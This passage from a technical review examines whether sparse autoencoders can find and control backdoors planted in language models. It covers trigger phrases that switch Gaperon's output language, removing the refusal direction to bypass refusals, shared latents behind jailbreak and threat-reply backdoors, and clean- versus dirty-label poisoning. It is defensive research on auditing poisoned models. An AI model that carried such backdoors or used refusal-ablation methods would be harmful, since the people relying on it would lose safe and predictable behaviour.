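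They then replaced the errors in the residual stream at the last token with their averages, in every layer except the final two, and the score dropped to 0.13. Restoring 25 latents in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to hold information that the model later turns into features the SAEs have latents for. The errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most.

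Copying only the errors from a prompt with the other grammatical number shifted the model towards the other verb, which suggests that the errors contained specific information about the subject. The researchers use this result to argue against the alternative explanation that later layers simply work badly when they receive an activation with its error missing or averaged out. They did not test whether the linear or nonlinear part of the errors was responsible.

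Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. Later researchers found that this difference disappears when the random direction is replaced with the direction between two real activations, so SAE errors are about as damaging as meaningful changes in the activation. In Engels and colleagues' own tests, adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered the model's performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

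Whether the backdoor works can therefore depend on what a researcher does with the SAE's error. Adding the error back lets the trigger's signal reach later layers intact, so the backdoor works even though no latent explains it. Dropping the error removes most of the signal, and the backdoor may fail. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, some of the SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained on trigger-free data cut the rate of triggered switches to French to 16%.

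A researcher who knows the trigger could look for a large contribution from the error at the trigger's last token. By the identity above, subtracting the error on a matched clean prompt from this error gives $a\,t - \Delta$, which is close to the trigger direction when the reconstruction hardly changes. But subtracting the clean activation from the triggered one gives $a\,t$ without any SAE, so the error is more useful for showing where the dictionary fails than for finding the trigger.

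### The refusal direction as a measured analogue

The refusal direction in chat models is a better-studied example of a direction that matters to behaviour but is rare in ordinary text. This single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Removing it makes the model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers can calculate the direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, then check whether an SAE represents it.

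One comparison used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. The researchers trained two SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of the model, each with 32,768 latents and an L1 penalty, using 400 million tokens per SAE. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Everything else was the same, and they put the Pile text into the model's chat format.

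Each SAE reconstructed its own kind of text better, but not dramatically so.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless instructions, then approximated the direction with the best combination of the top-ranked latents. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate it better than the chat SAE did with one.

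The closest chat latent fired mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest Pile latent fired on words such as "bomb" and seemed to track mentions of harm in general. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction from the model bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the true refusal direction, and clearly better than removing the Pile latent's direction.

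The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a latent for them, while text about harm is common enough that it does learn one. This is the second outcome above, in which a related latent carries part of the signal. They trained only one SAE on each dataset for each model, so random seeds could account for some of the difference, and all the models were small.

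*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and found that SAEs trained on base models transfer fairly well to the chat versions. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text, and applied them to the chat models. Moving from general text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 points better than the transferred ones. The Qwen models lost very little, which the researchers attribute to the conversations in those models' original training data.

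They argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. On tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, the same SAE reconstructed both reasonably well, but the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active latents.

They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B's chat version from the latents that fired most distinctively on harmful instructions.

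| Latents used | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | Share of squared length captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% |

Even 64 latents captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction. By the earlier calculation, the 64 closest of 65,536 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would also capture about a quarter of it. But Galichin and colleagues chose latents because they fired on harmful instructions, not because they matched the refusal direction, and latents chosen that way are much less likely to capture that much of it by chance.

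The causal tests are more convincing. When they removed the 64-latent approximation from the chat model, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, the same as when they removed the true direction. Adding the approximation on harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time. When they selected latents using the base model's activations, the approximation was much less effective in both tests. An imperfect reconstruction can therefore carry enough of a direction to control behaviour, if researchers know which prompts to use when selecting latents.

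A trigger is a harder case than refusal. The Pile contains some harmful instructions and a great deal of text about harm, so an SAE trained on it has latents related to refusal. Clean text may contain nothing similar to a trigger that pairs an arbitrary phrase with an arbitrary behaviour. The selection step would also fail in a blind audit, because it needs prompts that contain the trigger.

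## A trigger-free dictionary tested on a model with a known backdoor

Antoun and colleagues studied models whose backdoors they already knew. They trained some of their SAEs on text without the trigger, then used triggered prompts to test whether any latent responded to the trigger phrase and whether any could turn the backdoor on or off. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't run these tests, so the results probably overstate what such an auditor would find with the same SAEs.

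### The Gaperon models and their two triggers

*Gaperon* describes models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of English, French and code. Besides the French trigger, each model has a second trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", which switches English to German. Like the French trigger, the German one had 25,600 training samples, and it works on 98.3% of test passages in the 8-billion-parameter model. But German makes up less than 1% of the training text, so the models are probably much weaker in German than in French.

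Lasnier and colleagues had already found that the triggers reuse many of the attention heads that matter for ordinary French and German. They compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens, to separate the response to a trigger from the response to Latin in general. Ordinary Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, relied on largely the same heads, so these heads seem to encode the output language in general. When the researchers disabled the heads shared by triggers and ordinary text, German became harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. French hardly changed in the two larger models, perhaps because they saw so much French in training that other components could take over.

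Kulumba and colleagues measured how much of the French trigger's signal passes through its last token. They replaced the activation there with one from a run in which common English words replaced the trigger. This removed about 95% of the effect on the French output at each of the three layers they tested this way. An SAE on the residual stream at that token therefore receives nearly all of that signal.

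Their French-English classifiers did not detect this signal in layers 17 to 26, so latents that an SAE learned from ordinary French might not detect it there either. The SAE experiments let us check this.

### How the researchers trained and scored the dictionaries

Most of the results come from layers 15 and 26 of the 8-billion-parameter model. By layer 15, attention heads have gathered the phrase into its last token, and layer 26 is at the end of the range of layers that the classifiers label as English. At each layer, Antoun and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. They used two widths (32,768 and 131,072 latents) and two sparsity settings, for a total of twelve SAEs per layer and training text. They also trained Matryoshka SAEs for comparison.

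Each SAE trained on 4 billion tokens from the mixture with roughly 0.02% triggered examples, the enriched mixture with roughly 1%, or a trigger-free version.

Even the 0.02% mixture seems to contain triggers at a higher rate than the model's own training text. That text included 51,200 poisoned samples across the two triggers, and each sample appeared once in 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so an even sample of 4 billion tokens would contain about 50 to 100 of them. The mixture has about 780, by the earlier estimate, which treats 0.02% as a share of contexts. An auditor with a random sample of the original corpus would therefore have fewer triggers than in the 0.02% condition but more than in the trigger-free one.

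To score the latents as detectors, the researchers recorded which ones fired on the last token of the phrase in 5,000 triggered prompts. They compared these firings with those on 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 trigger-free passages from the pretraining mixture, about 100 million tokens in all, and ranked the latents by F1 score.

The causal tests used the latents with the highest F1 scores from each SAE, up to ten, and excluded any that scored 0.05 or lower. The researchers ran these tests on 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each, had the model generate up to 64 more tokens, and used an automatic classifier to identify the language.

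- **Steering.** They steered with each latent at four strengths, from half to four times its estimated maximum activation on clean prompts, and recorded how often the model switched language.
- **Ablation.** They appended the trigger to each prompt and measured how often the model still switched with the SAE's reconstruction in place, before and after setting the chosen latents to zero.

They reported an ablation result only if the model still switched to its backdoor behavior on at least half of the prompts with the full SAE reconstruction in place, because otherwise the SAE would have suppressed the backdoor before they removed any latent. A latent counted as a detector if its F1 score was high and as a causal handle if either intervention worked. Only latents that met both criteria were candidates for the trigger mechanism.

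### How well the best latents detect the trigger

The table shows the best F1 score for the French trigger in each condition. The false-positive counts, which are not from the paper, are calculated by assuming that the latent fires on 99% of the 5,000 triggered prompts.

| Triggered examples in the SAE's training text | Best F1, layer 15 | Implied false positives | Best F1, layer 26 | Implied false positives |
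|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | about 2,100 | 0.17 | about 48,000 |
| About 0.02% | 0.946 | about 500 | 0.296 | about 23,000 |
| About 1% | 1.000 | almost none | 0.868 | about 1,500 |

These figures don't all come from the same kind of SAE. The 0.82 comes from an SAE on the attention output. Antoun and colleagues don't give the site for the 0.17 or the architecture for either figure, though JumpReLU was their default. Each of the other four figures is the highest score among JumpReLU SAEs across all three sites. At layer 15 with the 1% mixture, every site had an SAE that reached 1.000.

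The comparison depends on the SAE architecture. At layer 26 with the 1% mixture, the best Matryoshka SAE scored 0.959, well above JumpReLU's 0.868. At layer 15 with the 0.02% mixture, the best Matryoshka SAE scored 0.810, slightly below the best trigger-free SAE. The trigger-free score is far above 0.32, the median for JumpReLU SAEs trained on the 0.02% mixture. For German at layer 15, the best trigger-free latent, from a feed-forward SAE, scored 0.91, against 0.946 with the 0.02% mixture. So at layer 15, the best trigger-free detectors are not much worse than the best detectors from SAEs whose training text contained hundreds of triggers.

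To get from an F1 score to false positives, we can write it in terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed triggers (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

With 4,950 true positives and 50 misses, an F1 of 0.82 implies about 2,100 false positives, or roughly one per 47,000 tokens. More misses at the same F1 would imply fewer false positives, so the latent can have at most about 2,200, which would occur if it missed no triggers.

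The latent appears very selective because the test set contains 5,000 triggers. At a trigger frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, 100 million tokens would contain only 20 triggers. An auditor who read the text that activated this latent would then find about 100 false positives for every real trigger, and only false positives in clean text.

### What a trigger-free detector could be tracking

An F1 of 0.82 also means that the latent fires on at least 69% of triggered prompts. It is hard to see how accidental overlap alone could produce such a latent, although the researchers had a great many to choose from. If they trained all twelve SAEs on trigger-free text, there were nearly a million latents at layer 15. The latent more likely learned something in ordinary text that the triggered prompts share. Antoun and colleagues don't describe what else activates it, and there are at least three candidates:

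- **The last word.** Every French-triggered prompt ends with the same token, the last piece of "Magnificat". A latent for that word would fire on all of them and on the few thousand tokens of ordinary text where the word or a similar one appears.
- **Latin in an English passage.** The comparison text had translation requests and ordinary documents, but no set of fake Latin phrases like the ones Lasnier and colleagues used. A latent for any out-of-place Latin phrase could therefore score well.
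- **An upcoming change of language.** The attention heads that handle the trigger overlap with those that handle ordinary French, so a latent for switches into French could respond to both.

Small experiments could distinguish these three candidates. The French trigger still works 96% of the time with "Magnificat" moved to the front, so a latent that tracks the last word should stop firing on that version while the model still switches to French. A latent for Latin phrases should fire on the fake triggers, which don't change the language. Only the third candidate would be closely related to the backdoor's mechanism, and none of the three would be a dedicated trigger latent.

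### Why detecting a trigger doesn't mean controlling it

Most SAEs at layer 15 trained on the 1% mixture have an almost perfect detector for the French trigger, so they are a good test of whether detectors control the behaviour. Detectors on the attention and feed-forward outputs hardly control it. Steering never produced French on more than 2% of prompts, and ablation never reduced triggered switching by more than 2 percentage points, probably because the signal can bypass both sites through the residual stream.

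Residual-stream latents did much better. In the best SAE for French, steering with one latent produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and ablation cut triggered switching from 82% to 3%. In the same SAE, ablation cut switching to German from 92% to 0%, but steering never produced German.

In that SAE, the same latent was the best detector for both triggers, with an F1 score of 0.999 for each. It could score this well on both because the comparison text for each trigger left out the other one. All four residual SAEs in this group had a latent that detected both phrases almost perfectly. A perfect F1 score therefore doesn't show that a latent can tell the two triggers apart, or that it determines which language comes next. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues found shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. They found none in the smallest model, and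 they suggest that larger models develop a reusable component for detecting triggers.

Latents can also affect the behaviour without being good detectors. At layer 12 of the smallest model, no latent scored above 0.25 for the German trigger, but ablation cut triggered German by up to 86 percentage points.

The opposite happened at the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. The top latent for French fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on those prompts, and the words it made more likely were mostly common French ones such as articles and prepositions. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential latents on 92% of prompts. But steering with it and the two other candidates never produced French more than 3% of the time, and the rate of French on triggered prompts was slightly higher with all three ablated, at 77% instead of 71%. Antoun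 and colleagues conclude that these latents reflect the output language after the model has already selected it.

### Steering with trigger-free dictionaries

At layer 15, the trigger-free dictionaries had latents that could switch clean English prompts into either language. The next table compares their best steering rates with those of the JumpReLU SAEs trained on triggered text.

| Triggered examples in the SAE's training text | Steered into French | Steered into German |
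|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 93% |
| About 0.02% | 95% | 7% |
| About 1% | 89% | 0% |

From their trigger-free results, Antoun and colleagues conclude that an SAE can learn language-switching latents without triggered text, but that tracing how the literal trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger. The steering results support the first part well. The latents that produced French and German were both in residual-stream SAEs, whereas the best detectors were in the attention and feed-forward SAEs. Antoun and colleagues require a trigger mechanism to be both a strong detector and a cause of the behaviour, and no latent they report from the trigger-free SAEs is both.

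The rest of this analysis goes beyond what Antoun and colleagues argue. They tested only latents with an F1 score above 0.05, which limits how often the steering latents can fire on the comparison text. Even a latent that fired on all 5,000 triggered prompts would fall below that score if it had more than 190,000 false positives, about 0.2% of the comparison text. A latent for French text in general would fire far more often than that. So the latents that steer the model into French probably represent something narrower, such as a switch from English to French. An SAE could learn to represent such switches from ordinary training text, since the Gaperon corpus includes parallel texts, which pair passages in one language with their translations.

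The steering rates for German are harder to explain. Antoun and colleagues attribute the weak steering in SAEs trained on triggered text to the shortage of German in pretraining, which might prevent a single decoder direction from inducing the language. But in the same model, a single latent from a trigger-free SAE induced German 93% of the time. The model can evidently be steered into German, so the difference must come from the dictionaries or the choice of latents to test.

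The choice of latents for the steering test seems the more likely cause. If a dictionary has a dedicated trigger latent, that latent accounts for most of the signal on a triggered token, and the sparsity penalty discourages a language-switching latent from also firing. The language-switching latent then has a low F1 score for the trigger and is never tested. A trigger-free dictionary has no dedicated trigger latent, so the language-switching latent fires and becomes a candidate for steering.

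The rule for steering strength may add to the effect, since it sets a high strength for a latent that fires strongly on ordinary German and a very low one for a latent that fires only on the trigger. The SAEs with near-zero German figures may therefore have good German latents that the researchers never steered with. They could check this by going back to the SAEs trained on triggered text and steering with the latents most similar to the one that worked in the trigger-free SAE.

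### Whether missing triggers explain the lost behaviour

The trigger-free residual SAEs with the best steering latents also damaged the backdoor. With the SAE's reconstruction in place and nothing ablated, the model switched to French on 16% of triggered prompts and to German on none. The researchers report no ablation result for these SAEs because both rates are below the 50% minimum they set.

This is what we would expect if the dictionary had no latent for the trigger and most of the trigger's signal ended up in the reconstruction error. If SAEs with a trigger latent preserved the behaviour, that would be good evidence for this explanation, but the four residual SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained on the 1% mixture at the same layer gave mixed results.

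| Latents | Sparsity setting | Best F1, French | Triggered prompts still French | Best F1, German | Triggered prompts still German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | L0 = 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 0.999 | 92% |
| 131,072 | L0 = 1 | 0.998 | 89% | 1.000 | 92% |
| 32,768 | L0 = 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 11% |
| 131,072 | L0 = 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 33% |

All four SAEs had a nearly perfect latent for each trigger, but two of them still lost the behaviour. For French, those two did more damage than the trigger-free SAE. A missing trigger latent therefore can't be the only reason an SAE breaks this backdoor, and the 16% and 0% figures don't show that the lack of triggered text caused the loss.

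An SAE with a perfect detector could still break the backdoor in several ways. The latent may fire on every trigger but restore too little of the signal, or point in a direction that later layers don't use. The SAE may also reconstruct everything else on the token so poorly that the model no longer works properly, in which case the output might not be English either. Antoun and colleagues report how often the model wrote English after ablation, but only for the SAEs that passed the 50% limit, so we can't tell whether the others produced fluent English or nonsense.

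The two sparsity settings, an L0 of 1 and an L0 of 5, are puzzling. Taken literally, both are extremely low. Even the sparsest SAEs described in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* have an L0 of 10 to 20, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives an L0 of 91 for its SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size. An SAE with five active latents per token should also reconstruct activations better than one with a single active latent, but here the SAEs with the higher setting did far worse.

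One explanation is that 1 and 5 are weights on the sparsity penalty, not numbers of active latents. A JumpReLU model doesn't fix its L0 directly, and a larger penalty would leave fewer latents active and make the reconstruction worse, which would fit the table. The sample outputs also fit this explanation. With ten latents removed from the first SAE in the table, the model continued a passage about an educational innovator with a sensible clause about his school, which would be surprising if a single latent had to rebuild the whole activation on each token. However, Antoun and colleagues label the numbers as L0 targets, so this is only a guess. Their training plots show the actual L0, which would be a better number for comparing SAEs if the experiment were repeated.

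Either way, sparsity had a large effect on whether the backdoor survived, and Antoun and colleagues don't say which setting the two trigger-free SAEs used. If it was the one labelled 5, the losses of 84% and 100% of triggered switches are about what we would expect given the results for the SAEs trained on the 1% mixture. If it was the one labelled 1, the lack of triggered text is a much better explanation, because both SAEs with that setting preserved the behaviour when their training text had triggers. To settle the question, we would need to compare the reconstruction results of SAEs that match in site, width and sparsity and differ only in whether their training text contained triggers.

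### The trigger-free results at layer 26

Detection was poor at layer 26, where the best trigger-free score for French was 0.17. But the reconstructions of some residual SAEs preserved the behaviour, so the researchers could test the effect of removing latents.

| | With the full reconstruction | After ablating the top latents |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to French | 75% | 39% |
| Switches to German | 92% | 39% |

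The first column is direct evidence on whether a clean-trained dictionary can carry a trigger's signal. These SAEs were trained without triggered text, and in the residual stream the signal can only pass through the reconstruction, yet the backdoor still worked on most prompts. A dictionary can therefore pass on the effect of a trigger that was absent from its training text, even though its best detector for that trigger is weak.

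This also limits what we can conclude from the work of Kulumba and colleagues. Even if the signal is orthogonal to the direction that separates ordinary French from English, as they suggest, it can still lie mostly in directions found in other ordinary text. An SAE trained on clean text would learn those directions and therefore reconstruct the signal. Alternatively, these SAEs may have many active latents per token, which together approximate a direction that no single latent represents. Knowing the SAEs' actual L0 would help distinguish the two explanations here too.

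The ablation results don't favour SAEs trained on triggered text as clearly as the detection scores do. Removing latents from the trigger-free SAE cut triggered French by 36 percentage points. Removing latents selected the same way from the JumpReLU SAEs trained on triggered text at this layer cut it by at most 6 points with either mixture. For German, the drop was 53 points with the trigger-free SAE, 62 with the 0.02% mixture and 73 with the 1% mixture. With 100 prompts per test, each rate is uncertain by up to about 10 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference for French. However, each figure is the best result from a set of SAEs, and the sets may have differed in size between conditions.

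After ablation, the model still switched language on 39% of prompts in both languages, so the removed latents carried only part of the signal. Antoun and colleagues ran the ablation only on triggered prompts, so we don't know what else it disturbed. If the removed latents help the model write French in general, removing them could also damage its ordinary French. A test on French prompts without the trigger would show whether the ablation had weakened the backdoor without harming the model's French.

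### How much of this an auditor could find

The best-of-sweep figures are optimistic for any one dictionary, because the highest F1 score, the best steering rate and the largest ablation drop can each come from a different SAE in the group. The median for French at layer 15 with the 0.02% mixture was about a third of the maximum. Antoun and colleagues don't give medians for the trigger-free SAEs, so we can't tell whether 0.82 was typical. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't identify the best SAE, and would have to examine all of them or use whichever one they had trained.

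The researchers also relied on the trigger to choose latents within an SAE, since every latent they steered with or ablated had first ranked highly on triggered prompts. Without the trigger, an auditor could not compute F1 scores to make a shortlist and would have to steer with every latent in turn. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, the same 100 prompts and four steering strengths would require about 52 million generations. At 64 tokens each, that is 3.4 billion tokens, a little less than the researchers used to train each SAE. A well-funded auditor could do this, perhaps with fewer prompts.

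Such a search could find the latent that turns English prompts into French 91% of the time, but the result would be hard to interpret because a French-English model would be expected to have latents like that. This latent's connection to the trigger shows only when the trigger is in the prompt, so nothing else would identify it as part of a backdoor. A latent that produced plainly harmful behaviour would look more suspicious. The French backdoor may also be an unusually easy case for a clean-trained dictionary, since its payload is common in the ordinary text of the training mixture. If a payload were rare in clean text, the SAE might not learn a latent for it either.

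So far, the evidence comes from one family of models and two similar triggers. Antoun and colleagues also tried to train SAEs on the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, but the training didn't converge reliably. They ran early tests on Apertus, another open family of models, whose pretraining text includes 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that pair a trigger with replies in German. Perhaps because there were so few examples, the released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, so there was no working backdoor to look for.

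## Backdoors that existing dictionaries can partly represent

Antoun and colleagues trained their SAEs on the backdoored model with trigger-free data and found latents that could switch its language. Many open models have public SAEs that were trained before anyone planted a backdoor. Researchers have found latents in these SAEs that turn backdoors on and off, and in a few cases latents for the trigger itself. This is the best evidence that an off-the-shelf SAE can represent at least part of a backdoor.

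### Five latents that several backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud and colleagues planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B, and six of them in five other open models. The payloads vary widely:

- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with harmful requests.
- **Watching:** it replies with a fixed threat, "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- **Password-locking:** it refuses to work unless the prompt contains a password.
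- **Refusal:** it turns down harmless requests.
- **Country:** it gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country.
- **Sentiment (two versions):** it misclassifies reviews. The researchers planted one version by fine-tuning, like the other backdoors, and one by editing the model's weights directly.

They looked for latents that several backdoors use, in six steps:

1. Take 100 prompts that contain the trigger for one backdoor.
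2. Run them through both the clean model and the backdoored one, and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Encode both sets of activations with the same public SAE.
4. For each latent, subtract its average activation in the clean model from its average in the backdoored one.
5. Keep the ten latents with the largest shifts, up or down.
6. Repeat for the jailbreak, watching and password backdoors, and keep every latent that is in at least two of the three lists.

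Five latents in the Qwen3-8B dictionary passed. If the lists had been random picks from about 65,000 latents, we would expect about 0.005 latents to recur, so chance can't explain the overlap. The shared fine-tuning method might explain at least part of it.

The researchers then steered with each latent, subtracting its decoder direction on triggered prompts to see whether the attack failed and adding it on clean prompts to see whether the payload appeared. Each row of the table is one latent. The first number is the percentage by which subtraction reduced attack success, and the second is the percentage of clean prompts on which addition produced the payload. The researchers did not use the four backdoors on the right to choose the latents.

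| Latent | Jailbreak | Watching | Password-locking | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, weight-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| 25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| 33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| 40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
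| 59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Subtracting latent 33881 cut the fine-tuned sentiment attack by 96%, and adding latent 3459 produced that attack's payload on 89% of clean prompts. The zeros for password-locking understate the latents' effect, because the trigger there restores normal behaviour, and adding four of the five latents unlocked the model on most prompts. The latents failed more clearly on the weight-edited backdoor, where none reduced the attack by more than 42% or produced its payload on more than 30% of clean prompts.

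The researchers also fine-tuned the model on poisoned data while removing the shared directions from its activations. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 95% to 3% and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build many backdoors out of directions that the dictionary already has. It doesn't always depend on them, since the country backdoor's success rate on Gemma-3-4B only fell from 32% to 29%.

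### What text the public dictionaries had seen

Appendix B of the paper lists the layers, widths and download locations of the SAEs, but not their training text. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, trained on the same kind of text as the models' pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the SAEs for the chat versions on the models' replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists the Llama SAEs under a project on "misaligned personas". That project's training mix was about 70% general text, 30% chatbot conversations and 0.5% examples of insecure code and bad medical advice.

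Mahmoud and colleagues don't say what text the Qwen3 SAEs were trained on, which is unfortunate because all five shared latents come from one of those SAEs. But the training text matters little for the triggers, because they had no special effect on the clean model.

The training text matters more for the payloads. Whether a dictionary has a good latent for a chat behaviour depends on whether its training data included chat text, as *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found for refusal. The Llama SAEs' training data even included bad medical advice, which is close to the payload of the country backdoor. The training data for these dictionaries contained no triggers, but it may have contained text like the payloads.

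### What the shared latents could be tracking

The latents probably don't represent any particular trigger. The jailbreak's example trigger is "Current year: 2024", the country backdoor's is a line naming Singapore, and another backdoor uses the made-up word "BadMagic". A latent that detected one of these phrases would not be expected to control backdoors with different triggers.

The shared latents don't represent a single payload either. Subtracting latent 25828 stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse and greatly weakened one that makes it comply. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the latents encode a switch into whatever mode of behaviour the attacker has specified. The two sentiment backdoors complicate this, because they have the same payload but the latents control only the fine-tuned one well. Either the weight-edited backdoor produces the payload through a different mechanism,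 or the shared latents partly reflect a general effect of fine-tuning.

The sentiment results are also weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. For comparison, the researchers steered with a direction built from yes/no questions, such as whether the model is trustworthy, without using any trigger. Adding this direction produced the target label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors. A review classifier has few labels to choose from, and steering can apparently push it to the attacker's label without using the backdoor. The watching result is much stronger evidence. Adding latent 25828 produced the attacker's fixed reply on 98% of clean prompts, and a model that steering had merely disrupted would be very unlikely to write that reply.

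Detection scores also hint at what the dictionary contains. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well single latents separated triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-8B, the best latent averaged 0.82 over the six fine-tuned backdoors and scored 0.52 on the weight-edited one. A dedicated trigger latent should score close to 1, but the researchers seem to have taken their candidates from the jailbreak backdoor, so a better one could exist elsewhere in the dictionary.

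Finding the latents required triggered prompts and a clean copy of the model, but latents found using three backdoors also worked on others. An auditor who doesn't know a suspect model's trigger could therefore plant a few backdoors in a clean copy, find the latents they share, and steer the suspect model with those. On Qwen3-8B, where the trigger was a country, this would have produced unsafe advice on up to 78% of clean prompts.

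The auditor would have to steer the clean copy the same way, because some directions might make any model refuse or give bad advice. Even a successful search would reveal only the backdoor's behavior and leave the trigger unknown.

### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

Comparing a clean and a poisoned model only on triggered prompts mixes the trigger's effect with the general effects of fine-tuning, which can change a latent's activation even on text without the trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by running both models on both clean and triggered inputs. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and planted backdoors triggered by a rare token, a phrase or a sentence style.

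They found four kinds of latent. The table shows an example of each from Gemma, with its average activation in every condition. The last column is calculated from the others and gives the shift between the two models on triggered prompts alone.

| Kind of latent | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input | Shift on triggered prompts |
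|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | +13.7 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −14.9 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | +26.8 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | +7.0 |

The weight-modified latent shifts by 7.0, but in the poisoned model it is almost equally active with and without the trigger. The mixed latent shifts the most, but it is already very active on ordinary text. Ranking latents by shift alone, the method that produced the five shared latents, can therefore put some that have little to do with the trigger near the top.

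The interaction latent looks most like a backdoor latent because it is active only when the poisoned model is given the trigger. It doesn't detect the trigger's words, since the trigger barely affects it in the clean model (0.4 with the trigger, 0.5 without). It must represent something that the SAE learned from ordinary text and that the poisoned model now computes when given the trigger.

The way Zeng and colleagues chose latents suggests that these latents represent the backdoor's payload. They multiplied each latent's activation by how far its decoder direction favours the attacker's label over the correct one, and kept the latents for which this product changed most between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model on triggered inputs. This method would leave out a latent that only recognised the trigger, unless its direction also happened to favour one of the labels. The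 mix of latents depended much less on the kind of trigger than on how the attacker had poisoned the data, as we would expect if the latents represent the payload.

The paper's main finding is that the two kinds of poisoning tend to produce different types of latents. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels, while a clean-label attack adds it only to examples that already have the target label. Across all models, datasets and triggers, interaction latents made up 47% of the top latents under dirty-label attacks and 21% under clean-label attacks, where mixed latents were the most common at 46%. This would make clean-label backdoors harder to spot in a dictionary, because the latents they use are also active on ordinary inputs.

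The direction of this difference was the same in every robustness check, but the percentages changed. On Llama, doubling one activation cut-off raised the interaction share under dirty-label attacks from 49% to 96%. Some of the counts also look inconsistent. When the researchers expanded the list from the 20 to the 30 strongest latents on each side (for and against the attacker's label), the number of interaction latents fell from about 291 to 258, although the longer list should contain the shorter one.

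Their test of a defence shows more about what the dictionary can represent. They picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the inputs to be protected and a small clean set, then reset those latents to the values they had in a clean model on the same inputs. They didn't need to know the trigger, but some of the inputs to be protected had to contain it. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so any part of the trigger's signal that the dictionary had missed still reached the later layers.

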